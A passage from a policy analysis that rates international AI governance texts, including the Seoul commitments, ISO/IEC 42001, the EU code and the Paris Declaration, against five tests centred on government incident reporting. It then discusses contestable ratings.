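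Ostrand's government would probably object that a non-compliant grade punishes a country whose system works better than Sardova's. Drafters could partly address this objection by allowing an enforceable contract in place of a law, for example if the government buys computing power or models from every developer and makes reporting a condition of purchase. They shouldn't accept purely voluntary reporting, because a developer has the strongest reason to stop cooperating after its worst incident, when the government most needs the report.

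### All the candidates against the five tests

The table below rates each published candidate as a whole, not only on how it handles incidents. For severe risks, "Yes" means the text names biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For acceptance, only governments and national standards bodies count, and "Yes" would require both the United States and China.

| Candidate | Addressee | Assessability | Severe risks | Acceptance | Upkeep |
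|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code and OECD questionnaire | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Seoul commitments | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| European harmonised standards | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| International Network's testing guidance | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
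| OECD AI Principles | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation and questionnaire | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Paris Declaration | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |

European officials might dispute the EU code's "No" for addressee. The code works with the AI Act, which gives the Commission powers over developers, so one could reasonably judge them together and change the verdict to "Partly". But every time limit in Commitment 9 applies to the developer. The AI Office could leave a report unopened for a month without breaching the code, and under a standard for governments that delay should count as a breach.

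The ratings in the acceptance column depend heavily on whose consent counts. Companies in both the United States and China signed the Seoul commitments, so someone who thinks governments generally follow their leading developers could change the commitments' rating from "No" to "Partly". ISO/IEC 42001 could arguably be rated "Yes", since the standards bodies of both countries take part in ISO's AI committee. It gets only "Partly" because the American body is a private organisation, and because agreeing to a standard for companies is very different from agreeing to be reviewed.

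The Paris Declaration's rating of "Partly" for addressee could arguably be higher or lower. Heads of government signed it, which supports "Yes". But "policy makers, researchers and developers" share the promise on incidents, so a government that had done nothing could say it was waiting for the companies, an excuse it would not have under the whistleblower promise.
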